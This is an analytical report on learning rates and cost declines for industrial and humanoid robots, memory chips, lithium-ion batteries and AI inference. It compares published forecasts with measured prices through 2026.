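In January 2026 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put the market value of robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. It did not name the year, but it must have meant 2024, because its 2025 figures came out only in September. Dividing that value by the 542,076 robots installed in 2024 gives an average price of about $30,800. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* put the previous year's value at $16.5 billion, which works out at $30,500 per robot, so the average price had stopped falling, at least for the moment. The September release does not include a market value for 2025.

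These averages are rough because, as Müller explains, IFR estimates the world's market value from five countries. One is China, which installed 54% of the world's robots in 2024, and IFR has had to estimate China's sales value itself instead of getting it from a national association. But no plausible correction would bring $30,800 close to $11,000.

The volume error might explain the price error, since an experience curve predicts higher prices when the industry produces less. This is easy to check with a learning rate of 50%, because the price is then inversely proportional to cumulative production. ARK's starting price may also have been too low. ARK expected costs to fall by 50 to 60%, so it must have started from $22,000 to $27,500. That is lower than any average that Jurkat and colleagues give for 2017, when prices ranged from about $29,000 in China to $79,000 in Germany. The world average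 was probably around $40,000.

In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. The calculations assume that manufacturers had made 3 to 4 million robots by the end of 2017 and that ARK expected sales to grow at a steady rate.

| Learning rate | Starting price | Robots sold, 2018–2025 | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $27,500 | 12.6 million (ARK's forecast) | $5,000–7,000 |
| 50% | $27,500 | 3.9 million (actual) | $12,000–14,000 |
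| 50% | $40,000 | 3.9 million (actual) | $17,000–20,000 |
| 25% | $40,000 | 3.9 million (actual) | $28,000–30,000 |

ARK's learning rate and sales forecast imply a price well below the $11,000 it published. That figure happens to be close to what a 50% learning rate would give at the actual volume, so the shortfall of 8.7 million robots does not explain why the price forecast failed. The low starting price explains about $5,000 to $6,000 of the gap between the forecast and actual prices, and the learning rate explains most of the rest. A learning rate of about 25% would have come close to the actual price.

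Inflation complicates this verdict. American consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2017 and 2024, so $30,800 in 2024 was worth about $24,000 in 2017 dollars. If BCG's forecast was in constant dollars, it was almost exactly right. ARK still missed by more than half, but its learning rate looks less unreasonable, because the inflation-adjusted rate since 2017 is about 40%. Some of that surely reflects the shift to smaller and simpler robots. The rate tracks the average price of all robots sold, so an employer who needs the same robot as last year should not expect its price to fall at that rate.

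Korus also assumed that cheaper robots would find many more buyers. This is reasonable, but it lets errors compound. If the assumed learning rate is too high, the forecast price is too low, which raises the sales forecast, which adds to cumulative production and lowers the forecast price again. Sales needed to grow by about 31% a year from 2017 to meet ARK's forecast, but they grew by about 6%.

Nobody outside ARK can trace the source of its 50% learning rate. IFR's quality-adjusted index gives a similar rate, 53%, if cumulative production doubled twice between 1990 and 2005, but the match may be a coincidence. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, looked for an experience curve for robots and found none it trusted. Its table of learning rates includes ARK's figure with a warning that the underlying data are not public.

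### Humanoid prices

Humanoids appear to have a very high learning rate when prices are compared across different models. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree offered its H1 for about $90,000 in 2023, its G1 from $16,000 in 2024 and its R1 from $5,900 in 2025, a fall of 93% in two years. Even if cumulative production of humanoids had grown a hundredfold in that time, the learning rate would be 34%.

But the H1, G1 and R1 are different robots. The H1 is about as tall as an adult man. The G1 is about 1.3 meters tall and weighs 35 kilograms, and the R1 is smaller and lighter. The basic versions of the G1 and R1 come without dexterous hands, so they cannot pack a box. Unitree has shown that it can make a small humanoid cheaply, but not that an H1 now costs $5,900. Mixing different robots can also produce a false price increase. Adding Agility's $200,000 Digit to Unitree's prices would make it look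 as if humanoids had become more than thirty times as expensive between 2025 and 2026.

List prices may also be far from what customers pay, and well-funded humanoid makers can sell below cost for a while. Measuring a learning rate would require several years of actual selling prices and the number of robots sold. The prices would have to be for one model, or for different models with a correction for size, strength and hands. No humanoid maker has published such data.

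### The learning rate behind a humanoid forecast

Bank of America expects the cost of a humanoid to fall from $35,000 to under $17,000 by 2030, while annual shipments grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million. These figures imply an experience curve, though the bank does not present them as one. If shipments grew at a constant percentage rate, they would total about 2.4 million humanoids over the five years.

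The implied learning rate depends on how many humanoids existed at the start. The market-research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments in 2025, and IDC counted about 18,000. Manufacturers had shipped only a few thousand before that, so a total of about 20,000 at the end of 2025 is plausible, if a little high. From that base, cumulative production would double almost seven times by 2030, which implies that the cost would fall by about 10% per doubling.

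An error in the starting count would change the learning rate only slightly, to 9% with 10,000 humanoids at the start or 11% with 40,000. The date of the $35,000 cost matters more. If that is the cost at the end of 2026, when there would be about 110,000 humanoids, the same fall happens over fewer doublings and the learning rate rises to 15%.

A learning rate of 10% is cautious, well below the 25% that fits industrial robots since 2017 and the 18% average in the survey of manufacturing firms that the IEA reproduced. With a rate of 20% and the same shipments, a humanoid would cost about $7,500 in 2030. Bank of America's sales forecast, however, is very bold, since sales would have to grow by about 90% a year for four years. The International Federation of Robotics says that humanoids still have to match conventional automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs, which is a reason to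 doubt that customers will buy them so quickly.

If Bank of America overestimates sales as badly as ARK did, manufacturers will ship less than a fifth of the expected number. With a learning rate of 10% per doubling, a humanoid would cost about $22,000 in 2030 instead of $17,000. If sales matched the forecast but the learning rate were 5%, it would cost about $24,500.

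## Measured learning rates for semiconductors and batteries

Memory chips and lithium-ion batteries have far better documented prices than robots do. Forecasters treat them as precedents for how long costs can keep falling steadily. Every humanoid robot also contains both, so their prices are part of its cost.

### Memory chips

Experience lowers the cost of chips in an unusually obvious way, by reducing the share that are faulty. According to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), as much as 90% of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, but with practice a factory can get that share below 10%. If the factory costs the same to run, going from 10% to 90% working chips cuts the cost of each working chip by almost 90%.

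For years economists took the learning rate for chips to be 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced that number back through its citations. The figure in an economic model of the chip trade came from a 1983 report by a US congressional agency, which took it from a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study. The government study had calculated it from an investment bank's newsletter, whose data ended in 1975. Other published estimates ranged from 7% to 36%.

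For a better estimate, Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on 32 firms that sold dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer, between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of chip, each with four times the capacity of the one before. Firms' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices, on the assumption that a firm with a large market share charges a large markup:

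cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 means that buyers purchase about 1.8% more chips when the price falls by 1%. By this formula, a sole seller's cost is 44% of the price, while the cost of a firm with a tenth of the market is 94% of the price. The price of a new chip can therefore fall by more than half as rivals enter, without anyone getting better at making it. (Cost here is net of the future savings that each extra chip brings, which is why a firm may sensibly sell below its current cost at first.)

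The average learning rate was 20%, with a range of 10 to 27% across generations. Fitting a simple line to prices and world output gave 16 to 24%, so correcting for markups changed the estimate little. One reason is that the simple fit also assumes a firm learns as much from a rival's chips as from its own, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction from ignoring markups.

A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one. But rivals together make far more chips, so a firm with a tenth of world output would still get almost three-quarters of its experience from them if each rival chip counted for 0.3 of its own. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

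Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found that learning effects were smaller once it allowed for firms making several products at once, and that they were larger early in a product's life than later. Makers of humanoid robots replace their models often, as Figure did after its BMW trial. If robots are like memory chips, much of what a maker learns from one model will not help with the next.

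### Chips, bits and calculations

The 20% rate is for a whole chip within one generation, so it leaves out most of what made computers cheap. Suppose the industry sells a million chips of one generation and then a million of the next, which hold four times as much data but cost the same per chip. The cost per bit falls by 75%, even though the cost per chip hasn't changed.

| What the analyst plots | Change in price | Doublings | Learning rate |
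|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip against chips made | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Price per bit against bits made | −75% | 2.3 | 45% |
| Price per bit against chips made | −75% | 1 | 75% |

All three rates are correct, but only a price per bit is useful to a buyer who needs a fixed amount of memory. The price of a product built from chips also reflects improvements between chip generations if the product's function stays the same. A four-function pocket calculator adds and multiplies whichever chip is inside, and its price fell by 30% per doubling in the early 1970s, according to *Learning Rates for Energy Technologies* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2001).

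For AI, the natural unit is an amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 33% a year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year. If cumulative computing power grew at the same pace, the learning rate is about 26%. The rate is 22% if cumulative computing power tripled each year, and 33% if it doubled.

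Three years of data on performance per dollar are a weak basis for a forecast because they contain only one large jump. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimated learning rate would therefore be near zero using only the data before mid-2024 and very high using only the data after. The next jump depends on what the next generation of chips can do and what its maker charges for it.

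### Lithium-ion batteries

Battery researchers have longer records but still disagree about the learning rate. Published estimates for lithium-ion cells ranged from 14 to 30% when Ziegler and Trancik (2020) tried to explain the differences in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*. They combined 90 data series on prices, sales, patents and performance, tracing them to their original sources where they could. The price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage fell by about 97% after the first commercial cells appeared in 1991.

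From 1992 to 2016, the estimated learning rate was 20.4% for all battery cells and 24.0% for cylindrical cells, the oldest shape. Both prices fell by about 13% a year. The rate for cylindrical cells is higher only because their sales grew less, so the same price decline occurred over fewer doublings of cumulative production. Measuring production in kilowatt-hours instead of cells lowers the rate for all cells to 18.9%, because newer cells hold more energy and cumulative production therefore grows faster.

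The energy density of the best cells also rose, from about 200 watt-hours per liter in 1991 to more than 700 in 2018. When Ziegler and Trancik multiplied price per kWh by volume per kWh, which gives equal weight to proportional reductions in each, the learning rate rose to 26.6% for all cells and 30.9% for cylindrical ones. They acknowledge that the equal weighting is arbitrary. Volume hardly matters for a stationary battery, so the 20% rate for price alone is the better figure there. A humanoid has to carry its battery, so its maker benefits from the higher density, though probably less than the equal weighting implies.

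The choice of years matters as much as the choice of unit. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a learning rate for every period of at least seven years between 1991 and 2016, and the results covered nearly the whole range of earlier estimates. By comparison, the statistical error on their main figures is only about one percentage point. When they extended the price series that earlier researchers had used, the projected date for cells to reach $75 per kWh (in 2018 dollars) ranged from 2009 to 2027. Cells averaged $78 per kWh in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall 20% in 2024* (2024), which is a little over $60 in 2018 dollars. The most pessimistic projection was therefore at least three years too late, and the most optimistic was roughly a decade or more too early.

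Robot makers buy battery packs, not bare cells. A pack also includes a casing, wiring, cooling and control electronics, which raised the price from $78 for cells to $115 for a pack in 2024. If cells get 20% cheaper and the rest of the pack does not, the pack gets only 14% cheaper.

### The price rises of 2022 and 2026

The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed lithium-ion battery pack prices since 2010, when the average was $1,474 per kWh in 2025 dollars, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). By 2025 it had fallen to $108, an average drop of about 16% a year, though the price rose in two of those years.

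In 2022 the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 7% after inflation, to $151 per kilowatt-hour. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-ion Battery Pack Prices Rise for First Time* (2022) attributes the rise to the cost of raw materials and components. Demand almost doubled that year, to 603 gigawatt-hours, according to Sustainable Truck & Van. Even if cumulative production grew by only half, a learning rate of 19% implies that the price should have fallen by about 12%.

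The average price of a battery pack rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kWh, according to a BloombergNEF survey published on December 1 (Joule Post, *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh*, 2026). Packs for electric cars rose only 2%, to $104, while racks for stationary storage rose 23%, to $89. *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (Colthorpe, 2026) reports that storage installations were on course to grow by 45% that year, and that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand for lithium iron phosphate cells, the cheapest common type. So prices rose most where sales were growing fast, the opposite of what an experience curve predicts.

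Governments added to the increase. Tariffs and the cost of local production pushed North American packs up 16%, to $145, against $88 in China. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%* (陆, 2026) reports that China cut its tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April and introduced a 2% consumption tax in September. It also quotes an executive at Envision, which makes storage systems, who says that lithium carbonate has since dropped from about 210,000 yuan a ton to about 80,000 and expects that alone to make storage systems at least 15% cheaper to build. A change in the price of one raw material can thus move the cost almost as much as a doubling of cumulative battery production.

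BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou argues that such price swings rarely change the trend over five or ten years (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). The price fell after 2022, reaching $115 in 2024, which supports her view. But part of that drop came from manufacturers with too much capacity competing for customers, so the 2024 price may have been unusually low.

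BloombergNEF's forecasts offer another check. In its 2021 survey, it suggested that the average could fall below $100 by 2024, as Energy-Storage.News' *BloombergNEF* (2021) reported. In its 2022 survey, it moved the date to 2026. After the 2024 survey, it still expected less than $100 in 2026, and $69 in 2030. It based this forecast on price and volume data, according to Transport Topics' *Price of EV Battery Packs Falls Most Since 2017*. BloombergNEF works in constant dollars, so the last column of the table approximately removes inflation.

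| Survey | Forecast per kWh | Actual price | In the survey year's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under $100 by 2024 | $115 | About $99 |
| 2022 | Under $100 by 2026 | $117 | About $103 |
| 2024 | $112 in 2025 | $108 | About $105 |
| 2024 | Under $100 in 2026 | $117 | About $110 |
| 2025 | $105 in 2026 | $117 | About $113 |

The three-year forecast from 2021 was almost exactly right, partly by luck, but the one-year forecast from 2025 got the direction wrong. Five forecasts are too few to prove much, but they fit Stoikou's view that the curve is more reliable over a decade than over a year.

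### How much of the fall production causes

Batteries got cheaper as production grew, but research also grew. In Ziegler and Trancik's data, the price follows cumulative patent filings even more closely than cumulative production, and falls by 40% each time filings double.

*Drive Down the Cost*, a study of the electric-car industry, tries to isolate the effect of production on battery costs. It models how drivers choose cars and how car and battery makers set prices, then uses this to estimate the battery cost for each car model. It finds a learning rate of 9.2%, less than half of Ziegler and Trancik's figure. The two studies cover different batteries and years, so the gap isn't all due to method.

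Wartime evidence suggests that increasing production does lower prices. During the Second World War, governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because weapons had become cheap. In a study described by Our World in Data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that prices fell faster as wartime output surged and more slowly once it shrank.

A forecaster who expects research, competition and production to continue as before can reasonably use a learning rate of 19 or 20% for batteries. Someone who argues that a boom in robots would itself make batteries cheaper should use a rate closer to 9%. The boom would also add very little to battery production. If manufacturers shipped 1.2 million humanoids a year, as Bank of America expects for 2030, with 2 kWh of storage in each, they would need 2.4 gigawatt-hours of batteries, compared with world demand of about 1,200 gigawatt-hours in 2024.

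### The measured rates compared

| Product | Period | Unit | Learning rate | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 1974–1992 | Chip, within one generation | 20% | 10–27% by generation | Irwin and Klenow |
| Pocket calculators | Early 1970s | Calculator | 30% | Not stated | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
| AI chips | 2023–2026 | Computing performance | About 26% | 22–33%, depending on growth in volume | Calculated from Epoch AI |
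| Lithium-ion cells | 1992–2016 | kWh | 20.4% | 14–30% in earlier studies | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Lithium-ion cells | 1992–2016 | kWh, adjusted for volume | 26.6% | 30.9% for cylindrical cells | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Electric-car batteries | Not stated | Estimated cost | 9.2% | Not stated | *Drive Down the Cost* |

Most of these rates are close to 20 or 30%. Memory chips and batteries have several advantages that robots lack, so robots may not have similar rates.

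Batteries and memory chips have standard units, which robots lack. A kilowatt-hour of battery capacity was the same thing in 1992 as in 2016, and a buyer could replace one firm's 64K memory chip with another's.

According to Our World in Data, the world had 0.13 megawatt-hours of lithium-ion cells in 1991, less than two Tesla batteries' worth, and 78,000 in 2016. Volume doubled about 19 times over that period, so one unusual year barely changes the slope of the experience curve. Industrial robots, by comparison, have gone through about one doubling in the past eight years. Long series help for the same reason, and Ziegler and Trancik's estimates vary less as the period gets longer.

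Buyers also kept wanting the same thing from each product. Ziegler and Trancik mention Ford as a case where this changed. Ford's costs followed an experience curve while it kept making the Model T cheaper, but its price per car stopped following the curve when the company turned to comfort, performance and safety. Humanoid makers are still adding hands, sensors and strength, so their prices may not follow a curve either.

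Interruptions in production can erase all the benefits of experience. McDonald and Schrattenholzer cite Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner, which had a negative learning rate, as good evidence that manufacturers forget what they have learned.

Chips and batteries are also a biased sample, because forecasters remember them for having become cheap. Humanoid robots might turn out like the many products that did not.

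### What cheaper parts would save on a humanoid

Chips and batteries will probably keep getting cheaper whatever happens to robots. How much this lowers the price of a humanoid depends on their share of its parts cost. The following estimate assumes that the $35,000 humanoid from earlier has a $3,000 computer and a 2 kWh battery. Robot makers buy batteries in small quantities, as makers of buses and commercial vehicles outside China do, so the estimate uses the $207 per kWh that those makers pay according to Kothari. It assumes the computer gets cheaper at Epoch AI's rate and the battery at 13% a year.

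| Part | Cost now | Cost after four years | Saving, as a share of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | $414 | $236 | 0.5% |
| Computer | $3,000 | $609 | 6.8% |
| Everything else | $31,586 | $31,586 | 0% |
| Total | $35,000 | $32,431 | 7.3% |

Even this is generous, because a robot's computer also contains a circuit board, memory and cooling, which may not get cheaper as fast as AI chips. For the robot to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, as Bank of America expects, the cost of everything else (motors, gears, hands, sensors and assembly) would have to fall by about half. Nobody has a learning rate for these that is nearly as good as those for cells and chips.

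Replacement batteries add little to the robot's hourly cost. If a charge lasts four hours, the robot needs 5,000 charges over a working life of 20,000 hours. If each pack lasts 1,500 charges, the packs cost about 7 cents per robot hour.

For the $35,000 robot in the earlier example, a 7.3% saving on hardware lowers the cost per human-equivalent hour from $13.50 to $13.24. Robot makers may well prefer to spend the same $3,000 on a much faster computer. If that helped raise the robot's speed from 50% to 60% of a person's, the hourly cost would fall to $11.25, a reduction almost nine times as large as the one from cheaper parts.

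## How fast the cost of AI inference falls

AI inference has become cheaper much faster than the chips it runs on, because developers keep finding ways to get the same answer from less computing. Estimates of the annual price drop range from less than twofold to 900-fold, where a twofold drop halves the price and a tenfold drop cuts it by 90%. Researchers have measured different things, so a forecaster who uses one of these rates needs to know what it measures.

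### Measuring a fixed-capability price

Inference gets cheaper mainly because new models do the same work for less, since developers rarely change the price of an existing model. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied models sold between 2024 and 2026. Developers of closed models, who keep the trained models private, changed list prices in fewer than 5% of months. Researchers therefore don't follow the price of a single model. They track a fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a stated level of performance on a given date.

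Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. It first chose a score, such as the 33% it assigned to GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Then it went through the models in order of release, keeping each one that scored at least 33% and cost less than every earlier model that did. Finally it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the prices. For GPT-4's level, the line rests on six models:

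| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Providers charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes, so these prices are an average that gives input three times the weight of output. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall, and data ending in May 2024 would give about 130-fold. The questions have four answer options, so a score of 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

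Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across all its benchmarks and scores, with a median of 50-fold. The highest figure comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's level on the same science questions, which fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold rate extends that pace to a full year, and Epoch AI was unsure that the fastest falls would last.

### Why the estimates differ

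Epoch AI measured the price per token, but an employer pays for a finished task. It left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they use so many more tokens. Newer models can also use fewer tokens for the same task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) compares two models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach that score, while in December GPT-5.2 used 5 million. The cost fell about threefold in eight months, even though the price per token almost tripled.

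Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying each model's token use by its prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. They fitted that cost against score and date, using models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones. Their main estimate is that the cost at a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

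| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Software repair is the closest of the three to paid work, but its estimate rests on 13 data points, and the interval is so wide that the cost may even have risen. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports a much faster decline on a different set of programming tasks, with the cost of a given score halving about every two months, or falling 64-fold a year. The cost of reaching GPT-4's level dropped from about $0.60 to $0.0014.

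How fast the cost falls depends heavily on the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. One likely reason is that the first model to reach a high score has no rivals, so its developer can charge a lot. Epoch AI starts each of its lines at such a model. Once several small models can reach the same score, the price has less room to fall. The cost of a new capability is therefore likely to fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

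Estimates for later years are also lower. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined benchmark scores into a single measure of capability and estimated how list prices changed at constant capability from January 2025 to July 2026. They fell by about 40% a year, with an interval from 10 to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the data, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is close to Epoch AI's method, and found that it fell only 1.6-fold a year at one level and 2.3-fold at a higher one. Zhang and colleagues, using a different measure of capability, estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year.

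Benchmark questions sometimes leak into training data, which can inflate a cheap model's score. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine main benchmarks that allowed a test. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated yearly fall from 40% to 29%, and from 59% to 32% in another version of the calculation. Epoch AI now calls its earlier price analysis weak evidence, partly for this reason, and gives a rough range of 5- to 10-fold instead.

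Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by price instead of capability. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (under $0.50 per million input tokens), every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones and every 3.59 years for flagships (over $5). These are falls of 47%, 36% and 18% a year. But a model that drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship group, so the grouping hides part of the fall. Du also applies the groups inconsistently, since the mid-priced curve starts at $61 although the group's limit is $5. For flagships, the fitted curve explains only 3% of the variation in price. Du's half-lives show that list prices at the top of the market have not fallen steadily, but they don't measure the price of a fixed capability.

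| Source | What the buyer gets | Data from | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from a model with a fixed score | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens, adjusted for capability | 2024–2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
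| Du | Tokens from models in one price range | 2020–2026 | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

For a task that AI has only recently learned to do, 5- to 10-fold a year is the most reasonable of these estimates because it includes all the tokens a model uses, though it is still a rate for benchmarks. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, but the data were limited because all the token counts came from one measurement in mid-2026. Zhu also cites a more optimistic study by Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

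### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in cost among better chips, better algorithms and competition. They started with open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and the price should fall only as fast as the technology improves. They divided that fall by the improvement in chips, which they put at 1.43-fold a year, to get the part that comes from better algorithms. Prices across all models fell faster than those of open models alone, and they attributed the difference to competition.

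| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The causes multiply, so 1.4 × 3.2 × 1.2 gives roughly 5.3. Algorithms, meaning any saving that does not come from the chip, are the largest of the three on both benchmarks. Developers train small models on the output of large ones, store a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, and teach models to reason in fewer words. They also build models that use only some of their parts at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token.

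The split is less certain than it looks in the table. The 90% interval for open models on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold, so wide that competition may have contributed nothing. In an earlier analysis with a different benchmark, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that open models got 3 to 4 times cheaper a year by one method and 12 times cheaper by another. Companies that run open models may also have cut their margins, which the method would count as better algorithms.

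Du's result is more extreme, attributing −0.9% of the fall to hardware and about 104% to a residual. But Du's data are prices, so the residual also includes shrinking profit margins and anything else Du did not measure. A contribution of nothing from chips is also hard to believe, because a dollar buys much more computing than it did a few years ago. Du's evidence on competition is better. The pace of the price fall changed around May 2024, when DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of what GPT-4 had cost.

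Open models got about 4.6 times cheaper a year on both benchmarks. A forecaster extending the trend should use that rate rather than the 11.7-fold fall for all models on AIME, because competition can lower prices only until sellers have no profit margin left.

### The best model gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on the three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models had become larger and reasoned for longer, so their use of computing grew faster than its price fell. This estimate comes from only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark.

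Both trends can hold at once, because one follows a fixed score and the other follows the record. Suppose that any given score gets 5 times cheaper each year, while the cost of the best model triples:

| Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in year 1 | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Record in year 2 | Not available | $300 | $60 |
| Record in year 3 | Not available | Not available | $900 |

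Someone who is satisfied with the performance of the first record-setting model pays $100, then $20, then $4, while someone who always wants the best model pays $100, then $300, then $900. Both series are accurate, but only the first shows the price of a fixed capability.

Benchmark scores overstate progress when developers raise them partly by spending more. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast with the cost of a run held constant. Holding the cost constant made much less difference for AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

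Because the best models are getting more expensive, AI may first become able to do a task at a price far too high for employers. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. After two years, the same task would cost $500 if the price fell tenfold a year, $2,000 if it fell fivefold a year, and $18,000 if it fell at Zhu's rate of 40% a year. The choice between published rates affects the forecast price far more than any plausible error in the starting price.

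### The price cuts of 2026

Zhu's main estimate stops at July 2026, just as a round of price cuts began. Woolf (2026) lists these cuts in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The table gives some of the changes, in dollars per million tokens for new input, output and cached input. Cached input is text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

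| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 / 6.00 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5, then 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 1.00 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5, then 5.5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

For a few weeks, the price of a fixed capability fell even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at $10 for input and $50 for output. On September 29 it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf considers comparable to Astra, at a fifth of that price. New models bring prices down in jumps, so a rate measured over a short period depends heavily on whether the period includes a jump. Annualizing a fivefold fall in 26 days would therefore give an absurd number, and Epoch AI's 900-fold figure is hard to use for the same reason.

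The standard price average, which weights input to output three to one, is the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Yet an agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of the text billed is cached. Woolf estimates that coding agents save 70 to 75%, assuming that cached text makes up 96 to 99% of their bill. Both figures seem too high. If 97% of the tokens are cached, 2% are new input and 1% are output, cached text makes up only 58% of the bill at the old prices, and the saving is 44%. Even so, an index that ignores caching would miss the entire saving.

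*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that two indexes of what customers pay also fell. By late October, the data firm Silicon Data's index had dropped 54% from its peak in May, to less than $1 per million tokens. An index of business spending from Ramp, which sells expense software, had dropped 48% since February. Both indexes average over all the tokens customers buy, so they also fall when customers switch to weaker models or when agents use more cached text. They therefore don't measure the price of a fixed level of capability.

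### Whether prices track costs

The price of inference will keep falling only if providers' costs do. Some of the 2026 price cuts probably reflect lower costs. According to Woolf, Anthropic attributed the lower price of Opus 5.5 to the model needing less computing than Opus 5. But OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% only 34 days after announcing it, and the cost of running the same model can hardly have fallen that much so quickly. Either OpenAI's margin was very large before the cut, or it was very small or negative afterwards. By OpenAI's own comparison, Luna at its old price would have offered worse value than a model from DeepSeek.

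The cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). If better algorithms let a chip do three times as much work in an hour, a provider can pay more for the hour, charge less for the work and still make money. The two prices alone therefore don't support Phillips's conclusion that the industry is selling below cost by a growing amount.

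Company accounts give a more direct but imperfect test. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that the company returned to an operating loss. Because operating costs include research and training new models as well as inference, Anthropic may earn more from running its models than it spends on running them and still make a loss overall.

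The loss as a percentage of revenue also depends on accounting. According to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue. If it excluded the share that the cloud companies keep, its revenue would be lower and the same loss would be a larger percentage of it.

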